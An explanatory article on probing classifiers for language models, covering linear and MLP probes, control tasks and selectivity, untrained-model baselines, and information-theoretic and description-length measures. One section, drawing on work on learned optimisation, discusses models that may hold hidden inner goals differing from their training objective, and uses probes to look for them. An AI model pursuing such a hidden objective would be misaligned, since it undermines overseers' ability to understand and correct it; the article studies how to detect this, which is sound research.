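# What probing classifiers can and cannot show about goals and beliefs in language models

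## What a probing classifier is and what is inferred from it

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small machine-learning model that predicts some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger model. If a probe can predict from the activations alone whether a sentence is in the past tense, then the activations contain something correlated with tense. Researchers in natural language processing began using the method around 2015 to find out what neural networks learn about grammar. It can also be used to study broader properties, such as whether a statement is true or what a speaker is trying to achieve. High accuracy on these properties may seem to show that the model believes the statement or has the aim. That conclusion requires several separate inferences, and the probe's accuracy by itself supports only the first, that the activations contain something correlated with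 the property.

### Language models, layers and representations

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector based on the text before it. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A last step turns the final vectors into probabilities for the next token.

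Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. The vector of activations that a model computes for a word or text at a given layer is the representation of that word or text at that layer. In a current model, this vector has thousands of unlabeled entries, and nobody specifies what the vector should stand for. Probing is a way to attach labels after training.

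### How to build a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a short critical review, describes the method in a notation that also fits the later criticisms. The original model f is trained on a dataset D_O and maps an input x to a prediction ŷ. Its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to an estimate ẑ of some property z. It is trained on a probing dataset D_P, which pairs inputs with their correct values of z. If f is a language model, ŷ is the predicted next token, while z can be any property that people can label.

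For example, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained a probe to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb. They labelled sentences from books by tense, half past and half present, and used 100,000 to train the probe, 10,000 to tune it and 10,000 to test it. One of their original models was a network they had trained to translate English into French. They froze it, meaning that they stopped changing its weights, ran every sentence through it and kept the resulting vectors. Then they trained the probe, g, to predict tense from the vectors. No main-verb form occurred in both training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by remembering particular verbs. It was right on 89.5% of the test sentences, while always guessing the same tense would have scored 50%.

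Freezing f matters because a probe that altered f during its training would describe a different model. Alain and Bengio (2016), who gave "probes" their name in work on image recognition, compared them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without changing it. Unlike thermometers, their probes could have trainable parameters, and much of the later trouble with probing comes from that difference.

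Alain and Bengio's probes were linear. A linear probe takes one weighted sum of the vector's entries per class and turns the sums into probabilities:

g(f_l(x)) = softmax(W f_l(x) + b)

W holds a row of weights for each class, b holds a constant for each class, and the softmax function turns the sums into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes, this means choosing one direction in activation space and a threshold along it. An MLP probe (a multilayer perceptron) adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output, and can learn more complicated rules. Researchers disagreed from the start about which kind to use. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, chose a linear probe so that it would only read out information and not compute it.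 Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, chose one hidden layer, reasoning that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from a good representation.

Belinkov's review writes the resulting score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), and the score depends on all four of these things. Using a different probe or a different set of labelled sentences can therefore change the score even if the original model doesn't change.

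### What researchers took a good score to mean

The earliest probing studies examined word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context, rather than language models. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) trained linear classifiers on word vectors in seven languages to predict properties such as part of speech, case, gender and tense. Köhn compared the results with a floor (always guessing the most common class) and an approximate ceiling (giving each word the class it most often has). Köhn took high accuracy to show only that the words of a class lie together in one convex region of the vector space, because a linear classifier divides the space into one such region per class. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used an ordinary regression model to recover facts of the kind found in databases, such as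 a country's population, from word vectors.

From 2016, researchers applied the method to networks that process whole sentences and drew larger conclusions from it. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, probed a translation system for grammar that nobody had built into it. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence vectors for length, word content and word order. They assumed that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vectors, the vectors don't encode it, or at least not in a useful form. Belinkov and colleagues treated the classifier's score as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense probe to mean that the network was storing "readable tense information".

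Hupkes and colleagues went furthest in what they inferred from probes. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to solve bracketed sums such as ten minus (five plus three). The network could do this by finishing each bracket separately and storing the partial results, or by keeping one running total. They trained probes to predict, at every step, the number that each strategy would hold in memory. Across 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket method, so they concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. This is better evidence than a single accuracy figure because it compares two rival hypotheses on the same test. But they also stated a more general rule than the experiment supports, writing that high accuracy indicates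 that the network computes the information and low accuracy suggests that its hidden state does not represent it.

Belinkov's review of these phrases finds the terms "quality", "readability", "extractability" and "usability", often used without a precise definition. Quality is an overall judgment of the representation, while usability concerns what someone could do with it. Readability comes closest to what a probe measures, as a result from Alain and Bengio shows. Each layer of a network works only from the output of the layer before, so it can't hold more information about the input than that layer did. Yet in ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the end, because the later layers had put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

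The early papers also contain results that should have made readers more careful about what they inferred from probes. Adi and colleagues found that a probe could predict a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with about 20% for always guessing the most common length. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced every word with a random one. The main cause they found was that averaging more vectors tends to give a vector of smaller magnitude, so the average carries information about sentence length even though nothing was trained to record it.

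The tense probe has a similar problem. Conneau and colleagues also tried it on a network of the same design with random weights, which had learned nothing about translation. The probe's accuracy was 89.2% on this network and 89.5% on the trained one, so learning to translate added almost nothing to the readable information about tense. Even the untrained network received ready-made word vectors as input, and in 95% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe can do well using traces of the individual words. Training helped more with recognising the top-level structure of a sentence, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.9%.

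### Why people looking for goals took an interest

An inflated probe score matters more when researchers are asking whether a system trained only to predict the next word might contain goals than when linguists are studying tense. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gave the worry about learned goals its standard form. It defines a learned inner objective, or "mesa-objective", as the criterion a trained model itself uses to select among possible outputs, as distinct from the criterion by which training selected the model. A model's behaviour can be consistent with both. For example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in those mazes can't show which. Behaviour also can't settle whether a system has an inner objective at all, since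 a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything. The paper therefore defines optimisation by whether the system searches through options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. Testing for this requires examining the model's internals, and a probe is an easy way to do that.

### Five claims that are easily run together

In a hypothetical example, a language model answers customers' questions about a vacuum cleaner in 2,000 conversations. In half of them, the prompt tells it to speak as a salesperson who wants to close a sale. In the other half, the prompt tells it to speak as an adviser who wants to inform. Researchers record the model's representation at a middle layer just before each reply begins, train a linear probe on 1,600 conversations to identify the role, and test it on the remaining 400. The probe identifies the role correctly in 384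 of them (96%). The conclusion that the researchers have found the model's goal of making a sale combines five claims, each of which requires evidence beyond what supports the previous one.

The first claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the representation better than chance. The test score establishes this, at least for conversations like these, but it doesn't show what information the probe uses. Only one of the two prompts contains the word "salesperson", and a trace of that word in the representation would be enough for the probe to score 96%.

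The claim that a model encodes a property means that the probe succeeds because of what the model computed, not because of what the probe learned from its labels. Held-out accuracy depends on both, so it cannot separate them. It can help to compare the probe's score with its score on random labels, a comparison called selectivity, or with the score of a probe on an untrained copy of the network, as in the tense experiment. If a probe on the untrained copy scored 95% in the vacuum-cleaner case, the 96% would be almost no evidence that the model had learned anything about selling.

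The next claim is that the model uses the information, so that it affects the output in the way its content would predict. Belinkov's review points out that researchers train g after f is finished, and f's own task plays no part in g's score, so the score cannot show whether f relies on what g found. This point is no longer controversial. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. They list "the model uses it" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from a probe alone. Testing this claim requires an intervention, an experiment that changes the representation and measures the effect on the output. Here the researchers might leave the salesperson prompt in place, shift the representation towards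 the adviser's side, and see whether the replies become less pushy.

Even if they do, the fourth claim, that the representation works as a goal, is still open, because the shift may have changed only how the model speaks. If the representation only makes "amazing" and "today only" more frequent, the model is using it, but as a style. A goal would lead the model to pursue an outcome in different ways depending on the situation. If the goal is to sell the cleaner, the model would mention instalments to a customer who finds it too expensive, talk about suction to one who worries about noise, and tell one who is ready to pay nothing further that might delay the sale. Beliefs call for a similar range of evidence. If the model represents the cleaner as out of stock, and this works as a belief, it should affect not only the answer to a direct question but also the promised delivery date and whether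 the model suggests another product.

Even then, the goal might belong to the salesperson. A language model writes the words of many different speakers, and information about what a speaker wants helps it predict what that speaker will say. The fifth claim is that the belief or goal is the model's own, which would require a state that persists when the role changes, including in roles with nothing to sell. The probe in the example is badly suited to finding such a state because it was trained to separate the two roles, so it responds to whatever differs between them. A goal that the model kept in both roles would not help separate them, so nothing in the training would lead the probe to detect it.

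## Control tasks as a test of whether the probe did the learning

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may come from what those examples taught it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue that if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In an extreme case, the representation gives only each word's number in a dictionary. These numbers don't encode grammar, but a large probe trained on them could still learn to label nouns and verbs. Testing on new sentences doesn't remove the problem, because a probe that has learned the task will also do well on them.

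### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a second task with arbitrary answers and measured how well it did. Their main real task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, to each word in a sentence.

To build the control task, they drew one tag C(v) at random for each word type v, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. They drew common tags more often, so that the overall mix of labels stayed similar. Every occurrence of a word then received the tag drawn for it, whatever the sentence. "Run" might count as an adverb everywhere, and "the" as a plural noun. For a sentence of T words, the control labels are:

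f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

To solve this task, a probe must identify the word each vector belongs to and recall the tag drawn for that word. No rule links the tags of different words, so the probe must memorise each one. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, which limits its maximum score.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In the notation of Belinkov's review, where D_P,Rand is the probing dataset with random labels:

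SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand)

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked". The possible answers are positions in the sentence, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

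### Results on ELMo

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers that read text in both directions. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-marked grammar. For pairs of words, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe. These are some of the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent.

| Property | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
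|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
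| Dependency edges | The same MLP with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the MLP learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score. This doesn't prove that the MLP memorised the real tags, since a probe that can memorise may still use grammatical information when it is available. The linear probe can also memorise to some extent, since it got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right.

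Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control, so the larger layer had far more capacity than the real task needed. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise thousands of individual words. For dependency edges, this reduced accuracy on the real task too much, and weight decay, which penalises large weights in the probe, worked better.

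Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, switches off randomly chosen entries during training. It made the part-of-speech MLP slightly less selective, although it made the bilinear probe considerably more selective. Researchers normally use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test scores. A small gap does not rule out memorisation here, because most words in the test sentences also occur in training, so memorised tags work on the test set too.

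Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the linear probe and the large MLP. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had labelled it singular. They hypothesized that the MLP found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them itself. They suggested thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than as thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had.

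Selectivity doesn't single out one correct probe, though. On dependency edges, an MLP with two hidden layers remained the most accurate probe (92.8%) even after tuning for selectivity, so a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure. Pimentel and colleagues, whose information-theoretic argument Belinkov summarises, drew the opposite lesson about probe design and recommended the most complex probe available.

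### Comparison with untrained networks

An older test keeps the real labels but trains the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, as Conneau and colleagues did for tense. Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* that the result depends heavily on the amount of labelled data. With the full training set, an MLP probe tagged parts of speech with about 94% accuracy from an untrained recurrent network and 97% from the best language model. With 1% of the sentences, the scores were about 75% and 95%. Giving each word its most frequent tag in that small training set would have scored 82%, which is higher than the probe's score on the untrained network.

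Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector, and the probes did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with those from any trained one. Hewitt and Liang's control can miss this kind of memorisation because each of its labels depends only on the word itself.

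The two tests can also give different results. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers with an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on the untrained network. The probe was therefore barely more accurate on the second layer than on the untrained network, but the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must rely more on what ELMo computes from context.

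A single untrained copy may also be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a statistical test. It uses B random copies and computes:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. In an experiment on the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already available in the word vectors. The test measures whether training made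 the property easier to decode.

The same comparison gave a much clearer result for a property closer to belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that four kinds of simple probe separated true from false statements about animals, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. All four scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a randomly initialised one. So these probes did not construct the distinction from arbitrary features. But training also teaches a model which words tend to occur together, and a probe might be detecting that instead of truth.

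Neither test shows whether the model needs the property for its own task. Researchers have studied this question with control datasets, in which the property does not help the model do its task.

### Do random labels isolate the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, objected that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. They compared ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed, put 200 trainable vectors in front of the text, and had GPT-2 predict the tag as the next token. They repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

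| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for every method between the two versions of GPT-2, so it depends on more than the probe. The two tests also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting is the least selective of the three methods, but on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which would make it the method that learns least by itself.

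The objection is correct about the strong claim. GPT-2 can't contain tags drawn at random after its training, but it does contain word identity, which a probe needs to apply the tags it has memorised. Control accuracy therefore measures both the probe's capacity and how easily it can recognise words. Hewitt and Liang relied on this to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity is still a reasonable way to compare ordinary probes on the same representation, but it is harder to interpret across different representations.

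The experiment doesn't establish that prompting avoids the problem, either. Its trainable vectors act through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising those layers also removes most of what the method can use. On the trained model, prompting learned 74.5% of the arbitrary tags. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trainable vectors might still learn the task, and that they don't know why the method does so well on the trained network and so badly on the randomised one.

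Selectivity can even fall below zero because words are so easy to recognise. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative throughout for two properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. These properties depend mostly on context, while the control labels depend only on the word. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained. A negative value therefore doesn't show that a property is absent, and zero is not a natural threshold for passing the test.

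Selectivity is also a noisier measurement than accuracy, because it is the difference between two scores. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on selectivity's error that is twice the bound for a single score. In the paper's example, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so selectivity needs four times as much data for the same guarantee.

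### Controls for longer texts

Belinkov's review notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Unlike words, most sentences don't recur, so if researchers give every sentence its own random label and test on new sentences, no probe can beat guessing, however much it can memorise. Wang and colleagues had this problem with properties of short word sequences. None of the test sequences had occurred in training, so the control probes failed completely, and selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

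*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, makes the same point in favour of a design in which no word occurs in both the training and the test set. Memorising words then cannot help, so a control for it is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to the control in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies networks that track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. The control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. On the odd-or-even task, control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. If the test sequences were new, though, any probe would be expected to score near 50% on the control.

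Controls can still catch other shortcuts in these settings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers function vectors, which are activation vectors that can make a model carry out a task, such as naming an object's colour. With one Llama model, an MLP probe ranked the right colour in its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but it scored 88.2% with control labels. There were only about eight colours, so the probe could do well by ranking common colours highly. The control matched or beat the real probe in all six models tested.

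A control for memorisation has to randomise labels over something that recurs in both training and test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use position for this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, and recorded the activations at every token. They then copied each recorded vector into a second run, where the prompt told the model to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if this run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the vector alone, and tested it on new questions.

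Success is more common at earlier positions in the reasoning than at later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating a vector's position, without detecting anything about the solution. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test for this. Their origin control gives every vector at a given position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising positions. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between a label and its question.

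| Model | Real probe (AUROC) | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Position evidently explains only a small part of the average result, though individual tasks vary much more. Qwen's probe scored about 0.80 on both grade-school mathematics and a puzzle about three people swapping objects, but its selectivity against the origin control was 0.262 on the mathematics and 0.091 on the puzzle. On causal judgement, it scored only 0.524, and its selectivity against the same control was slightly negative. These controls account only for position, so a probe might still be detecting particular words that tend to occur where the copied vector works.

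### A control for the salesperson probe

The vacuum-cleaner experiment, whose probe identified the model's role in 96% of test conversations, has the same problem with recurrence. Randomly labeling individual conversations would be useless, because every test conversation is new and any probe would score about 50%. The prompts do recur, but there are only two, one for each role. Labeling them randomly produces either the original task or the same task with the names swapped, and the probe would score 96% on both.

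The researchers would first need more prompts. Suppose they write 40, with 20 for each role, and use each prompt in 50 conversations, 40 for training and 10 for testing. For the control, they pick 20 prompts at random, label every conversation that uses them "salesperson", and label the rest "adviser". They train a new probe on these labels, then repeat the random draw and the training several times.

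If the real probe still scored 96% and the control probes averaged 94%, the probe would be able to recognise individual prompts and memorise a label for each. The 96% would then be poor evidence that the model had encoded anything about selling. The model might still have encoded it, since a representation can identify the prompt and also encode the speaker's aim. The researchers could try a smaller probe and see whether the control score falls while the real score stays high. They could also train on 32 of the prompts and test on the other eight, so that memorising prompts no longer helps.

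A control score near 50% would make it unlikely that the probe had succeeded by memorising prompts. But if all 20 sales prompts contain the word "salesperson", the probe could still identify the role from that word, even in prompts it has never seen. The control would not detect this, because its random labels do not correspond to the word. To rule this out, the researchers would have to write prompts that convey the aim of selling in different words, and check that a probe on an untrained copy of the model fails on them.

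## How powerful a probe should be, and what its failure shows

Hewitt and Liang recommend replacing a probe that memorises with a smaller one, as long as accuracy stays high. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should instead use whichever probe scores best, however complex it is. Their argument implies that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model. In much of the later work on probe design, researchers look for something better to measure.

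### The argument for the best-scoring probe

Let T be a property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the model's representation of the word. Pimentel and colleagues start from the idea that a probing study asks how much information R carries about T. Information theory has a standard measure of this, the mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property T, the average uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone looks at the representation R. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and uses it as well as possible.

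Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because this would require the true probability of every label given every representation. A probe supplies an estimate of these probabilities. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r), where q(t | r) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. It is related to the true uncertainty as follows:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p‖q)

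The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that the probe's errors cost. It is never negative, so a probe can overstate the remaining uncertainty but can't understate it. It follows that:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest one.

For example, suppose that half the sentences in a dataset are in the past tense and half in the present, so that H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits, equivalent to always giving the correct tense a probability of about 54%. The representation then carries at least 0.1 bits about tense. An MLP probe has a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, equivalent to a probability of about 87%, so the representation carries at least 0.8 bits. The two results are compatible because each gives only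 a lower bound. The true value is between 0.8 and 1 bit, so the linear probe missed at least 0.7 bits. Anyone who trusted the linear probe because it was simple would have wrongly concluded that the representation contains almost no information about tense.

Cross-entropy must be measured on new examples, since a probe can bring it close to zero on the training set by memorising the answers. But if a probe does well on new examples, Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between saying that it learned the task and saying that the representation encodes the property. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of how people learn words.

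In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) use the same equations to defend the distinction. A probe's cross-entropy equals H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q), so it can be low because the representation is rich or because the probe has learned the task well. If probes on two models get different scores, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the difference comes from the representations or from how well the probes learned the task.

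### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues then ask what researchers would learn from a probe that made no errors. Let S be the whole sentence. The model computes R from S, and computation can't add information about T, so I(T;R) can't be larger than I(T;S). Now suppose that every sentence gets a unique representation. Then some function maps R back to S, and the same rule applies in the other direction: I(T;S) can't be larger than I(T;R). The two must be equal:

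I(T;R) = I(T;S)

If a model gives every sentence a distinct representation, that representation holds exactly as much information about a property, such as part of speech, as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on any such model as on the plain text. The score would measure a fact about English, namely how far its sentences determine parts of speech.

In 2020 the uniqueness of representations was an assumption, though a mild one, since two sentences would get exactly the same vector only by coincidence. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama. For any two different prompts, the weights that give both the same vector at the last token form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids this set with probability one, and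 a finite amount of gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found none with the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm takes the vectors at every position in one layer and tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long. It is a much stronger decoder than any ordinary probe because it runs the model to check each guess. Different vectors can also be hard to tell apart. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart.

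### Control functions

To give their estimates a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function c discards part of the representation, and the gain is the information lost by doing so:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

In their experiments, c replaced BERT's vector for a word, which depends on the sentence, with a vector that is the same in every sentence, so the gain measured what the rest of the sentence contributes. They tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

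In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits using BERT and 0.39 bits using fastText, a standard set of fixed word vectors. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% (in Korean). On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two linked words, BERT did better in every language, but by no more than 12.2% (in English).

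In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, reaching −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, since discarding the context can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training the probes on finite data. That difficulty is also a problem for their recommendation, because they chose the best of 50 probes and the error in these six languages was still larger than the effect they were trying to measure.

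A control function changes the representation and keeps the real labels, while a control task changes the labels and keeps the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the two methods nearly coincide if researchers calculate selectivity from cross-entropies instead of accuracies. Both then estimate the information with the same error, apart from terms that don't depend on the probe:

KL(p‖q) − KL(p_c‖q_c)

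The subscript c marks the control. The error is small when the probe fits the real data and the control data about equally well. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word. The result therefore holds for comparing probes on one representation but not for comparing different representations.

The experimental support is weaker. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single method gave correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. This suggests that all these rankings are noisy.

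### Ease of extraction

The main reply to the argument from mutual information is that a model contributes by making information easier to extract, as the later layers of Alain and Bengio's image classifier did. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation but complain that hardly anyone had defined ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. So Xu and colleagues specify a family V of predictors that the observer can use, and measure how much the representation helps the best of them:

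I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The information about a property T that a family of predictors V can use from a representation R is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach without the representation, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the information that a linear probe can use. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, so a later layer can have more of it than an earlier one.

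On this definition, the linear probe and the MLP probe for tense are both useful, but they test different things. The argument for linear probes is that later components of a network begin by taking weighted sums of a vector's entries, so a linear probe reads what is immediately available to them. The argument against is that those components then apply non-linear steps. Saphra and Lopez (2019) added that training doesn't usually aim to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect it to be.

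### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the probe's complexity in their measure. They imagine that Alice has a set of representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, the number of bits would be the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the examples. Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also convey what it has learned. The total number of bits is the description length.

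One way to do this, the variational code, is to send the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights that don't need much precision are cheap to send, and training removes hidden units that cost more than they save. The other way, the online code, never sends the weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and its training procedure, so that the same data would give them identical probes.
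2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on these examples, and Alice uses it to compress the next block, which takes the total to 0.2%.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

A representation gets a short online code if a probe can learn the property from few examples. Sending the roles in the 1,600 training conversations about vacuum cleaners would take 1,600 bits without a probe. Suppose Alice sends the first 100 roles this way, and a probe trained on them needs 0.2 bits for each of the other 1,500. The total is 400 bits. With another model's representations, the probe needs 0.9 bits for each of the next 700 roles and 0.2 bits for each of the last 800. The total is then 890 bits, although both probes end up equally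 good.

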